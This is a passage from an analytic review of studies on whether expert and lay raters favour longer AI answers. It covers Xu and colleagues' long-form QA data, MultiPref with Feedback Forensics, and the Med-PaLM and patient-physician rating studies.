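By a rough calculation, real completeness could account for most of the result. It was decisive in 12 of the 50 expert justifications, or 24%. If the more complete answer was always the longer one, and the other decisions were split evenly between long and short answers, the length rule would be right 62% of the time (24% plus half of the remaining 76%). Reaching 68% would require completeness to decide 36% of choices. That is not far from 24% given the small samples, and examples and specific detail also add words. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that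 the experts took a shortcut.

The same calculation doesn't rule one out, because the 24% comes from what the experts wrote after choosing. For example, one expert compared answers to the question of why people go bald on the top of the head but not the sides. The expert preferred the model's answer because it gave two causes, hormones and exposure to sunlight, while the human answer gave only one. But the expert also wrote that baldness is genetic and that hereditary pattern baldness accounts for 95% of cases, which leaves little room for sunlight as a cause. The answer seems to have earned credit for listing a second cause, whether or not that cause was sound. Xu and colleagues present this as an example of experts valuing completeness, and it may be, but an expert who relied on the appearance of completeness could have written the same justification.

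The experts reported spending 15 minutes on two short answers, which is some evidence that they had little need to rely on shortcuts such as length or polish. But much of that time presumably went into writing the justification, and nobody recorded when they decided which answer was better.

The data don't support a firmer conclusion because the experts and crowdworkers judged different questions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge for the justifications, and the answers came from different systems. The length gaps within pairs also differed, and the averages in the table don't show how large they were. A gap of ten words will sway hardly anyone, but the historians sometimes compared a short paragraph with several hundred words. The simplest check would have been to show the crowdworkers the experts' pairs, but they didn't see them.

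The 129 pairs in the expert data are too few to separate the effects of length and completeness, which rise together. Xu and colleagues did not score each answer's completeness independently of the preference. If differences in length and completeness had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the 129 pairs would estimate length's own effect about as precisely as 46 pairs in which the two were unrelated. The better approach is to collect pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete.

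### Larger datasets from 2026

Two newer collections are much larger. Neither compares experts with lay raters, but one comes close to supplying the missing kind of pair.

Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, collected 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese across 15 topics. Their ten raters either worked in a relevant field or had taken relevant courses, so some were experts only in a loose sense. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and two people judged it independently, with agreement at a kappa of about 0.65. The procedure was to list the key pieces of information in a reference answer, check which of these each answer contained, and choose the answer that covered more of them accurately, or declare a tie. Raters were instructed not to mistake eloquence for accuracy and to consider whether any extra material was relevant or merely verbose.

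With ties excluded, a length-based rule, which presumably again chose the longer answer, matched 42.7% of the English verdicts and 56.9% of the Chinese ones. The longer answer therefore lost more often than it won in English.

This was partly because of how the researchers prepared the answers. They chose human answers with similar upvotes or exam marks, and model answers from two systems of similar strength, so the quality gaps were small. They also told GPT-4o to clean up the human answers and make them more verbose without adding facts. For example, it turned a student's note that a province has few plains and is prone to natural disasters into a full sentence explaining that most of the province is mountainous. The researchers checked 100 rewritten answers and found a new substantive point in only one. Much of the extra length in the human answers was therefore padding, which would weaken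 the usual link between length and completeness.

The English result shows that trained raters do not necessarily favour longer answers. But raters who check facts against a reference have little opportunity to be swayed by length, whatever their training. Laypeople might do nearly as well with the same reference and instructions, but Fan and colleagues did not include a lay group. Xu and colleagues' experts had to remember or look up what a complete answer would contain, which is closer to what companies ask of expert raters when no reference exists.

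Fan and colleagues also had six AI judges predict the expert verdicts in Xu and colleagues' data. The judges matched between 65.8% and 74.2% of the verdicts, and GPT-5, a model from 2025, matched 68.9%. The length rule, which ignores content, had matched 68%. Much of what AI judges could predict about these experts may therefore have been predictable from length, although a judge and the length rule can reach similar scores by getting different pairs right.

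The other collection, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), is two orders of magnitude larger but has much less to do with experts. It combines 1.3 million preferences from existing sources. Most come from votes on Reddit and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The rest come from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site for chatbots, and from judgments compiled by Xu and colleagues, most of them made by crowdworkers. In the Reddit and Stack Exchange data, an answer counts as preferred if it appeared later than its rival but scored higher. Nobody verified the voters' expertise, though some no doubt know their subject.

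Upvotes also don't reliably predict expert opinion. When Xu and colleagues' experts compared two human answers, they chose the one with more upvotes only 62.4% of the time, averaged over fields.

Jahan and colleagues used automatic tools to score nine properties of each answer in a sample of 5,074 pairs, then fitted the same kind of equation as for b and c. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Conciseness had a weight of 0.17 and factuality only 0.05. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, which the researchers suggest may reflect verbose answers that scored well on relevance but lost the vote. Another possibility is that the relevance scores overlapped too much with those for coherence and completeness for the equation to separate them.

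The low weight on factuality resembles the crowdworkers' weak response to planted errors, but it is much poorer evidence, because a tool that often misjudges facts would also produce a low weight. The equation has no term for length. It measures conciseness by the density of meaningful words, so a long answer can score well on it.

The researchers analysed length directly only when testing AI judges. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 pairs, and in 248 of these it picked the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same in 248 of its 432 disagreements. Both models therefore favoured length somewhat more than the voters did. The paper does not report how often the voters chose the longer answer, so their rate can't be compared with the experts' 68%.

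## Experts and crowdworkers rating the same ten thousand response pairs

Xu and colleagues couldn't compare how much each group favours length, because their experts and crowdworkers judged different answers. In MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues described in 2025, both groups judged the same answers. The experts chose the more verbose answer about three percentage points less often. There would also have been a gap of that size if the experts had merely been less consistent than the crowdworkers.

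### Four human verdicts on every pair

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used MultiPref to test a way of training models on how strongly people prefer an answer. They report that the dataset has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant domain judged every pair. Raters gave an overall preference and said whether it was clear or slight. They also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justified their choices.

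Both groups rated the same pairs, so they faced the same differences in length and quality, which removes the main problem with the earlier comparison. If the better models in the dataset also wrote more, that affected experts and crowdworkers alike. The two groups may also have been recruited in more similar ways than usual, since Kaufmann and colleagues call all 227 raters crowdworkers, which suggests that the experts also did the work as online tasks.

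The prompts are less suited to testing expertise. They come from existing collections of chatbot requests, such as WildChat and ShareGPT, so many are presumably everyday questions where a degree helps little.

### From choices to a strength score

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit that measures which traits of an answer are associated with human preference. The figures here come from the revised version of their paper of the same name.

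For each pair, an AI annotator (Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google) marks which answer shows a trait more, for instance which is more verbose, or declares that the trait doesn't apply. It does this for 40 traits without seeing which answer people chose. The toolkit then compares the marks with the raters' choices:

strength = kappa × share of usable votes

A usable vote picks one answer, as opposed to a tie or a failed annotation. Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 50% because the annotator sees the two answers in random order. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, and strength is the difference between the number of pairs in which the human choice matches the mark and the number in which it doesn't, divided by the total number of pairs.

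For verbosity, the experts and crowdworkers together had a kappa of 0.35, and 96% of votes were usable. They therefore chose the more verbose answer in about 65 of every 100 pairs and the less verbose one in about 31, for a strength of 0.34. A negative strength means raters tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

Two of the researchers checked the annotator by marking ten traits themselves on 101 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Where both the researchers and the annotator marked a trait as applicable, they agreed 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose and 89% of the time on which was better structured.

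### How much less the experts followed length

Findeis and colleagues split the experts' verdicts into two sets, each with one verdict per pair, and did the same for the crowdworkers. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, also judged every pair, which made a fifth set. The researchers published the five traits on which the five sets differed most. The percentages below are averages of each group's two sets.

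| The answer... | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo | Experts against crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo against crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 | 16% weaker | 3% stronger |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 | 16% weaker | 2% stronger |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 | 16% weaker | 36% stronger |
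| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 | 12% weaker | 14% stronger |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 | 6% weaker | 27% stronger |

The experts favored verbose answers slightly less than the crowdworkers did, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. It averages 0.06, whereas two sets from the same group never differ by more than 0.02. If 96% of votes were usable in both groups, the experts chose the more verbose answer in about 66% of usable pairs and the crowdworkers in about 69%.

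In Xu and colleagues' earlier data, the length rule predicted experts' choices better than lay raters'. But when both groups judged the same pairs, experts followed length a little less than lay raters did, so the earlier difference probably had more to do with the answers than with the raters.

The row on formal language is relevant to the substitution hypothesis because experts might rely on a professional tone instead of verbosity. Experts favored formality slightly less than crowdworkers did, and in both groups the preference for formality was about a third as strong as the preference for verbosity. Experts might still rely on other substitutes, such as citations or technical vocabulary.

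### Less swayed or less consistent

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler heuristics than experts, and that GPT-4 Turbo may follow even simpler ones. This would explain why the scores rise from left to right in the table. But inconsistent choices lower every strength score, for the same reason that they shrink b and c.

A small amount of inconsistency could account for the experts' lower strength for verbosity. If a group copied the crowdworkers' choices in 84% of pairs and tossed a coin in the other 16%, its strength for verbosity would be 0.31, the same as the experts'. Its scores on every other trait would also be 16% lower than the crowdworkers'.

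The experts' scores come close to that pattern. If all five crowdworker averages were 14% lower, each would be within about 0.013 of the experts' average, and the margin of error on a single set is 0.01 to 0.02 either way. The smaller drop for bold and italics, 6%, is hard to distinguish from 14% because those scores are so low and are rounded to two decimals.

GPT-4 Turbo's priorities differed from the crowdworkers' in a way the experts' did not. Its scores tracked verbosity about as closely as the crowdworkers' did, but depended noticeably more on formal language and bold text. No single adjustment for consistency would therefore make the crowdworkers' scores match GPT-4 Turbo's.

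Raters can be inconsistent without being careless. The two physicists who disagreed about the ocean-wave comparison both had reasons, but disagreement like theirs will look like noise in any average. Experts with strong personal views on what makes a good answer could lower every strength score even while reading more carefully than anyone else.

Ties could have a similar effect. Kaufmann and colleagues report that about 26% of preferences in MultiPref were ties, but they don't give separate rates for experts and crowdworkers. If crowdworkers called a tie in 20% of pairs and experts in 33%, the overall rate would be close to 26%, and the extra ties alone could explain the 16% drop, but only if ties were counted as unusable votes. Findeis and colleagues probably left human ties out, because the usable share for verbosity in the pooled data is 96%, which is too high if ties were counted as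 unusable. If they did leave ties out, the experts' inconsistency or different priorities would be more likely explanations for the drop.

### When correctness outweighs length

Strength also differs from b, the weight on length, because strength doesn't hold anything else constant. For example, the invented crowdworkers from the start of the report have b = 0.3 and c = 0.3, and the invented experts have b = 0.4 and c = 1.2. Both groups compare two answers, one of which is a unit longer than the other and equally likely to be a unit better or a unit worse.

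The crowdworkers choose the longer answer 65% of the time when it is better and 50% when it is worse, while the experts choose it 83% and 31% of the time in the same two cases. Both groups choose it 57% of the time overall, so by that measure length would appear to influence them almost equally, although the experts give it more weight. If c were somewhat larger, the experts would choose the longer answer less often than the crowdworkers and would seem to resist length, when they were only paying more attention to quality.

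The result changes if longer answers are usually better. When the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, the hypothetical crowdworkers choose it 62% of the time and the hypothetical experts 73%, so the raters who care more about quality look more biased toward length. Quality outweighing length could therefore explain the experts' lower scores in MultiPref only if length and quality were not closely related there.

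These explanations predict different results for correctness. If the experts are less consistent, their choices should follow correctness less closely than the crowdworkers' do, by roughly the same proportion as for length. If correctness outweighs length for the experts, their choices should follow correctness more closely.

### Correctness in the appendices

Findeis and colleagues report separate scores for experts and crowdworkers only on the five of the 40 traits where the two groups differed most. "Is more factually correct" isn't one of those five, so the groups' scores for it can't have differed by more than about 0.06. That limit rules out very little, because the strength for all raters together was only 0.07, and a drop of 16% would change it by about 0.01.

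The score is low mainly because the annotator marked one answer as more correct in only 14% of pairs. In those pairs, raters chose the more correct answer about 75% of the time (a kappa of 0.51). When one answer was more verbose, they chose it about 68% of the time. So the low score doesn't mean that raters cared little about facts. However, the annotator may have found few differences because it missed subtle errors, which experts are supposed to catch.

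The marks for correctness are also much less reliable than those for verbosity. In the check on 101 pairs, the annotator agreed with the two researchers on which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. Few of those pairs differed in correctness, so the 64% is a rough estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the 75%. If the annotator were right 64% of the time and its mistakes were random, even raters who always chose the more correct answer would match it in only 64% of pairs.

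Either the AI annotator did better on MultiPref, or its mistakes tended to favour the answers that people preferred anyway. The second possibility is plausible because, in the Chatbot Arena data, the annotator tended to mark the same answers as more correct, more verbose, better structured and more confident. Findeis and colleagues note that these links are probably often real but may be exaggerated by the annotator's biases. If an AI annotator mistakes long, tidy answers for correct ones, we can't use it to find out whether experts make the same mistake.

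A second analysis does little to settle the matter. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to annotate 1,000 MultiPref pairs, and crowdworkers had the higher strength on seven of the ten strongest traits. If inconsistency explained the experts' scores, all ten should be lower than the crowdworkers'. The three exceptions could suggest another explanation, but with so few pairs, chance could easily reverse three of ten small differences. The verbosity gap was wider than in the full data, at 0.23 for experts and 0.35 for crowdworkers.

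In this subset, the experts' strength for factual correctness was 0.20, almost as high as for verbosity. In the full data, with the other annotator and all raters pooled, it was 0.07, about a fifth of the 0.34 for verbosity. The ratio changed this much with a different annotator and sample, so we can't use these scores to work out how much length a rater would trade for accuracy.

Even the verbosity score depends on the tool. Findeis and colleagues ran the same ten traits and expert verdicts through VibeCheck, an earlier program for finding differences in style that also used GPT-4o-mini. Its scores had the same direction as the other tool's for eight traits, but were practically zero for verbosity and conciseness. Counting words would be a better test, since length is the one trait here that can be measured without AI.

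### Longer answers and better models

These scores don't show that length caused any preference. Findeis and colleagues say that a correlation with a trait doesn't mean raters were following it, and no rater in MultiPref saw the same content at two lengths.

MultiPref does not store its pairs in random order, and 77% of preferences went to the answer stored second. In an appendix, Findeis and colleagues recalculated their scores with a standard form of kappa, which accounts for how often the raters and the annotator each picked the second answer. Across all human raters, the strength for conciseness shrank from −0.29 to −0.06. The second answer must therefore usually have been the less concise one as well as the preferred one.

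The researchers reject this form of kappa because their annotator never knew the stored order, which is a fair reason to set chance at 50%. But if that order reflects which model wrote each answer, the shrinkage could mean that raters mostly preferred stronger models that happened to write more. If somebody arranged the answers after the voting, the shrinkage isn't evidence of this.

This uncertainty affects the overall scores more than it affects the gap between the groups, because experts and crowdworkers read the same answers. It still limits what we can conclude from the gap, since a rater who passes over a long answer from a strong model has not necessarily resisted its length or polish.

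### Checks the data would allow

MultiPref could answer more of these questions than the published figures do. The simplest check would be to compare how often the two experts agreed on a pair with how often the two crowdworkers did. Less agreement between the experts would support the inconsistency explanation. If they agreed at least as often as the crowdworkers while following length less, they must have shared some other reason for their choices.

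The separate verdicts on truthfulness would help a researcher estimate b and c for both groups on identical pairs. The researcher could count the words in each answer, take one expert's verdict on which was more truthful, and use both to predict the choices of the other expert and the two crowdworkers. Because experts may share professional habits, the researcher should then repeat the calculation with a crowdworker's verdict on truthfulness instead. Findeis and colleagues have released their trait marks, so most of the material already exists.

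Response times would be less useful for separating careful raters from hasty ones. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to use them to gauge how strongly a rater preferred an answer, on the theory that people decide easy cases faster. The times did not help, probably because raters also had to fill in the other verdicts and write justifications, so the recorded time covers much more than the choice.

### Other recent datasets

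Two other datasets come close to MultiPref, but each lacks something. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deliberately varied the length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness of answers, with vagueness meaning many broad claims with little depth. Recruited participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, 300 per study, judged the first four cues, with 100 pairs for each. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions often required subject knowledge. The two groups therefore had no pairs in common, and any difference between them could come from the cue as easily as from the raters.

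Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 preferences from lawyers, but none from crowdworkers, on 30 legal tasks. Expertise should matter far more on these tasks than in everyday chatbot requests. They value the lawyers' time for the whole dataset at about $48,500. Because the dataset is public, crowdworkers could rate the same pairs at a small fraction of that cost.

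## Physicians, specialists and laypeople in the Med-PaLM studies

Health questions are a harder test than everyday requests like many in MultiPref, because laypeople often cannot tell whether an answer is right. Google researchers had physicians and laypeople rate answers to health questions in studies of two models adapted for medicine, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, so the results are evidence about raters, not about current models.

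The researchers asked physicians and laypeople different questions about the answers, so the studies can't show whether length sways one group more than the other. They provide better evidence on how physicians respond to longer answers, and they include a small comparison of specialists with generalists.

### Separate questionnaires for physicians and laypeople

In the Med-PaLM study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) used 140 questions of the kind people type into a search engine or send to a medical library. A panel of clinicians wrote one set of answers, Med-PaLM wrote another, and Flan-PaLM, the general model Med-PaLM was built on, wrote a third. Nine other clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and India rated the answers without knowing where they came from. Five people in India with no medical background also rated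 them. One clinician and one layperson rated each answer.

| Share of answers that... | Raters | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with medical consensus | Clinicians | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| omitted important information | Clinicians | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| had incorrect or inappropriate content | Clinicians | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| could lead to harm | Clinicians | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
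| addressed the intent of the question | Laypeople | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| were helpful | Laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Whether laypeople look more or less impressed by Med-PaLM than clinicians depends on which measures are compared. Laypeople placed Med-PaLM 10.8 percentage points behind the clinicians who wrote answers on helpfulness. They look much less impressed than the clinicians who rated answers if that gap is compared with the one on consensus, which was 0.3 points, but more impressed if it is compared with the one on incorrect content, which was 17.3 points.

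The weight a group gives to length depends on the question it is asked. Wu and Aji's graduates rewarded length more when judging helpfulness than when judging accuracy. A physician has good reason to favour the longer answer when looking for omissions and the shorter one when looking for irrelevant content. A researcher would therefore have to ask physicians and laypeople the same question to compare b, the weight on length, between them.

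On these 140 questions, laypeople found the clinicians' answers helpful more often than Med-PaLM's, even though the clinicians' answers were shorter, with a median of 337.5 characters against 565.5. This doesn't fit the usual picture of laypeople choosing whichever answer is longer. With 140 answers of each kind, the gap of 10.8 percentage points is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce, although only five people did the rating.

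### What changed with Med-PaLM 2

In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested Med-PaLM 2 on the same 140 questions. The raters were six laypeople in India and 15 physicians in the same three countries, whose fields included family medicine, cardiology and surgery. Physicians again answered 12 questions about each reply, and laypeople answered two. The preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), gives the detailed results.

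| | Raters | Med-PaLM | Med-PaLM 2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with medical consensus | Physicians | 92.9% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Missed no important content | Physicians | 85.0% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Had no inaccurate or irrelevant content | Physicians | 81.4% | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| Could cause no harm | Physicians | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Directly addressed the question's intent | Laypeople | 73.6% | 89.3% | – |
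| Was extremely helpful | Laypeople | 17.1% | 64.3% | – |
| Median length in characters | – | 565.5 | 794 | 337.5 |

Laypeople strongly favoured Med-PaLM 2's longer answers, while physicians saw little difference between the models on most questions. The rating scales account for much of this contrast, although it also fits the expectation that length impresses laypeople but not physicians. Physicians had already given Med-PaLM more than 90% on consensus and harm, which left almost no room for improvement. Laypeople had rated only 17.1% of its answers "extremely helpful", so their ratings could rise much further. The earlier study reported that 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers were helpful, presumably because it also counted answers rated less than extremely helpful. By that measure, Med-PaLM 2 could have gained at most 20 points.

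The researchers also reused the earlier ratings of Med-PaLM instead of collecting new ones. If the lay raters in the second round were more generous, some of the improvement in ratings came from that generosity rather than from better answers.

When physicians compared the two models' answers directly, they also preferred Med-PaLM 2 on nearly every criterion, so the ratings don't show that laypeople were wrong to prefer it.

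### Physicians comparing answers side by side

The individual ratings covered too few questions to show a difference between Med-PaLM 2's answers and physicians' answers, so Singhal and colleagues ran a larger study that compared answers in pairs. For each of 1,066 consumer questions, physicians compared a Med-PaLM 2 answer with another physician's answer. They saw the two answers in random order, without being told who or what wrote them, and judged each pair on nine criteria. There were no lay raters. The percentages below are from the preprint.

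| Which answer... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better reading comprehension | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| shows better recall of knowledge | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| omits more important information | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
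| has more demographic bias | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| could cause more severe harm | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| is more likely to cause harm | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

Med-PaLM 2's answers did better on eight of the nine questions, and physicians' answers did better on the ninth, which asked about inaccurate or irrelevant content. The researchers did not ask for an overall preference, and these results don't establish one, since a physician who cares most about mistakes might give the ninth question more weight than several of the others.

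On the 140 questions with reported lengths, the longest physician answer had 615 characters, and more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than that. Under the length rule, Med-PaLM 2 would have won the great majority of pairs. As with the lawyers' first set of comparisons, this makes it impossible to estimate separate weights for length and quality.

The physicians who wrote the answers had no time limit and could look things up. They knew their reader would be a layperson of average reading ability, but had no particular patient in mind. They may have kept their answers short to suit such a reader. The physicians who rated the answers did not have to say which one a patient would find easier to use.

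### Where extra text helps and where it hurts

Extra text helps most directly on omissions because it lets an answer cover more. It also helps on recall, which the researchers defined as mentioning a relevant or correct fact. An answer with six correct facts will usually rate higher than one with three, even if the patient needed only three. Reasoning probably benefits too, because a longer answer has room to explain its steps. Med-PaLM 2's two largest leads were on recall and reasoning, and it led by nearly 58 percentage points on omissions.

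Raters had to say which answer contained more inaccurate or irrelevant content, so an answer twice as long with the same proportion of such content would lose. Because the question covers both irrelevant and inaccurate content, a physician who objected to an answer could have been resisting padding or catching errors. Physicians considered Med-PaLM 2's answers less likely to cause harm, which suggests that much of the unwanted content in them was irrelevant or only slightly wrong.

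On 240 questions written to provoke harmful or biased answers, physicians found inaccurate or irrelevant content in 15.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 34.9% of Med-PaLM's, even though Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer (a median of 964 characters, compared with 518). The physicians were evidently responding to what the extra text contained and not just to its presence.

The expected effect of length on harm is less clear. A longer answer can include a warning or tell the reader to see a doctor, but it can also include more bad advice. The verdicts on pairs are hard to reconcile with the individual ratings. Physicians rating single answers thought only about 7% of the human answers could cause any harm, but in the pairs they said the human answer could cause more severe harm 41.8% of the time. The questions came from the same sources, so most of those verdicts probably concerned answers that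 a physician would have called harmless on their own.

One explanation is that a side-by-side comparison reveals small risks, such as a missing warning, that raters overlook in a single answer. Another is that physicians formed an overall impression of which answer was better and let it influence every verdict. That would resemble what happened in Hosking and colleagues' study, where crowdworkers marked answers to the wrong question as less factual.

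An example from the preprint fits the second explanation. The question was whether incontinence can be cured. Med-PaLM's three-sentence answer was that incontinence is common, can be treated in several ways, and may or may not be curable depending on the cause and severity. Med-PaLM 2's longer answer defined the condition, listed causes and treatments, and recommended seeing a doctor. The physician who compared them judged that the short answer omitted more, which is plainly true. But the physician also judged that the short answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content and more potential for harm, although nothing in it is obviously false or dangerous.

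In pairwise comparisons on omissions, Med-PaLM 2 beat physicians by 64.0% to 6.3%, but beat Med-PaLM by only 42.7% to 14.0%. An Elo calculation that counts ties as half a win implies that Med-PaLM would beat physicians about 67% of the time. Yet when physicians rated answers one at a time, they found omissions slightly more often in Med-PaLM's answers than in the human ones. The pairwise results rank the sources in order of answer length, but the individual ratings don't. This contrast is only an inference, because physicians never compared Med-PaLM's answers with human ones directly, and the difference in individual ratings is small enough to be chance.

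Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the greater length of the model's answers may have improved their ratings, whether the answers were judged individually or in pairs. They describe a trade-off between leaving out important information and including unnecessary detail, and note that the best length depends on context that the question may not supply. In the earlier study, they had suggested that Med-PaLM omitted less than Flan-PaLM because its answers were more detailed, and that this detail also increased the risk of errors. The researchers did not shorten the model's answers or lengthen the physicians' in either study to see how much the verdicts would change.

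The physicians marked longer answers down for unwanted content, so they did not always favour length. They may still have given fuller answers some undeserved credit because those answers made a better impression.

### Specialists and generalists at the bedside

The Med-PaLM 2 study also included a pilot in which physicians with different levels of expertise judged the same answers by the same standard. Singhal and colleagues used 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford Medicine while treating patients in 2017 and 2018. Three clinicians without access to the model chose these 20 from a set of 66 questions that an outsider could reasonably answer.

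Each question had three answers. One came from a specialist in the same field as the physician who had asked it, one from a generalist, and one from Med-PaLM 2. The model drafted an answer and broke it into claims. It then searched the web for evidence on each claim and wrote a new answer from summaries of what it found. Another specialist in the field and 11 generalists ranked the three answers from most to least useful, without knowing who had written them.

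Specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while generalists were about evenly split. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that as models approach human performance, it may take highly specialised raters to tell them apart from physicians.

The pilot is too small to show whether that is true. With one specialist per question, 65% is 13 choices out of 20, and 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if specialists had chosen the model at least 15 times. The generalists made 220 rankings, but these also covered only 20 questions, so a few unusual answers could have changed their result.

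If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Specialists may have noticed weaknesses in the generalists' answers that other generalists missed. Generalists may have liked answers that resembled their own. The model's answers may also have looked more like a specialist's because they drew on research papers and medical websites. In that case, specialists would have been responding to a surface cue of their own, as the substitution hypothesis predicts.

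Length could also have contributed, but the article's main text doesn't report answer lengths for the pilot. If the model wrote much more than the generalists, as it did on consumer questions, then the raters with more expertise were the ones who favoured the longer answer. Otherwise, the result has no bearing on length.

The physicians also judged whether each answer contained anything so incorrect that it could harm a patient. Specialists cleared 17 of the model's 20 answers, 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists'. They cleared fewer of the model's answers than the generalists', even though they ranked the model's as more useful overall. The numbers are too small to rank the three sources by safety, but an answer can be useful in general and still contain a dangerous mistake.

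### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

A later study of Med-PaLM 2 did ask experts and laypeople the same question, but about bias rather than overall quality. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked whether answers were biased with respect to race, gender, income or other aspects of identity. Bias included stereotypes and information that was wrong for some groups or left them out. The 282 raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 consumers. Five of the equity experts also had medical training.

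Physicians, equity experts and consumers all rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to 240 questions, which included the 140 consumer questions and 100 deliberately provocative ones, many based on a prejudiced premise. Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. When the researchers took the majority verdict within each group, consumers reported bias more often than either group of experts.

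Physicians and equity experts reported bias at similar rates on seven new sets of questions designed to expose it: 14.1% of the time for physicians and 12.6% for equity experts. On ordinary health searches, physicians reported bias more often. Haste doesn't seem to explain the differences between the groups, because both spent a median of just over a minute on each item.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations of health, equity experts for social and historical ones, and consumers for what matches their own experience. Consumers may also have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the knowledge to judge. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers more than white ones. There was no independent standard of what counted as biased, so these differences don't show who was right.

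Length may also have affected some of the comparisons. On ordinary health searches, equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than Med-PaLM in 19.3% of pairs and more biased in 2.0%. For physicians, the figures were 2.9% and 1.1%, and they rated nearly all the other pairs as ties. Both groups favoured Med-PaLM 2 even more often when the other answer came from a physician, and physicians' answers were shorter than either model's on the earlier consumer questions. Equity experts mostly based their preference on whether an answer included different people's experiences. A longer answer has more room for that, so their training may have given them a legitimate reason to favour length that physicians didn't share.

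One small test did have a known error. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer to nine questions taken from earlier work on racial misconceptions in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one physician and one equity expert reported any bias in that answer. The other four physicians had the training to recognise the error, but they either didn't notice it or didn't count it as bias. The researchers mention fatigue and the breadth of the task as possible reasons why raters missed problems.

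## Patients and physicians rating the same medical replies

The Med-PaLM researchers mostly asked physicians and laypeople different questions, but other researchers have had patients and physicians rate the same replies, sometimes on the same scales. Much of this work follows Ayers and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that expert raters scored a chatbot's replies above those of physicians on a public forum. They did not have patients rate the replies.

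In the newer studies, raters' expertise more often affected how many errors they reported than which reply they preferred. Patients and physicians clearly disagreed about which source was better in only one study, and in that study the patients rejected the chatbot.

### Patients and specialists on a German health forum

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions that people had posted on a German health website, 20 from each of five medical fields. Physicians on the site had already answered them. In August 2023 the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and told it to write as if it were a physician. They removed phrases that would have revealed the source of an answer.

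The lay raters were 64 patients from a hospital and its partner practices. An average of 20 patients rated each reply from one to five stars for empathy and for whether it would have helped them. The domain experts were 15 physicians, three from each field, with at least five years of experience. They rated the replies in their own field on the same two scales, scored them for correctness and flagged potentially harmful advice.

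Patients and specialists both preferred the chatbot's replies to those of the forum physicians, by similar margins. Patients gave the chatbot 4.18 stars for empathy and the physicians 2.70, while specialists gave them 4.49 and 3.07. Both groups also found the chatbot's replies more useful, with patients rating them 4.04 against 2.98. Specialists judged them more correct (4.51 against 3.55) and less often harmful (about 5% of verdicts against 16.6%).

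Armbruster and colleagues do not report how long the replies were. The chatbot's replies were probably longer, as in most similar comparisons that report length, but how much this raised its ratings from patients or physicians is unknown.

Of the chatbot's 100 replies, 16 were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. The specialists gave these replies lower average ratings than the rest, at 3.93 versus 4.59 for usefulness and 3.84 versus 4.62 for correctness. Patients rated flagged and unflagged replies about the same. The researchers call this alarming and point out that recognising the danger often took specialised knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than three centimetres are more likely to lead to cancer.

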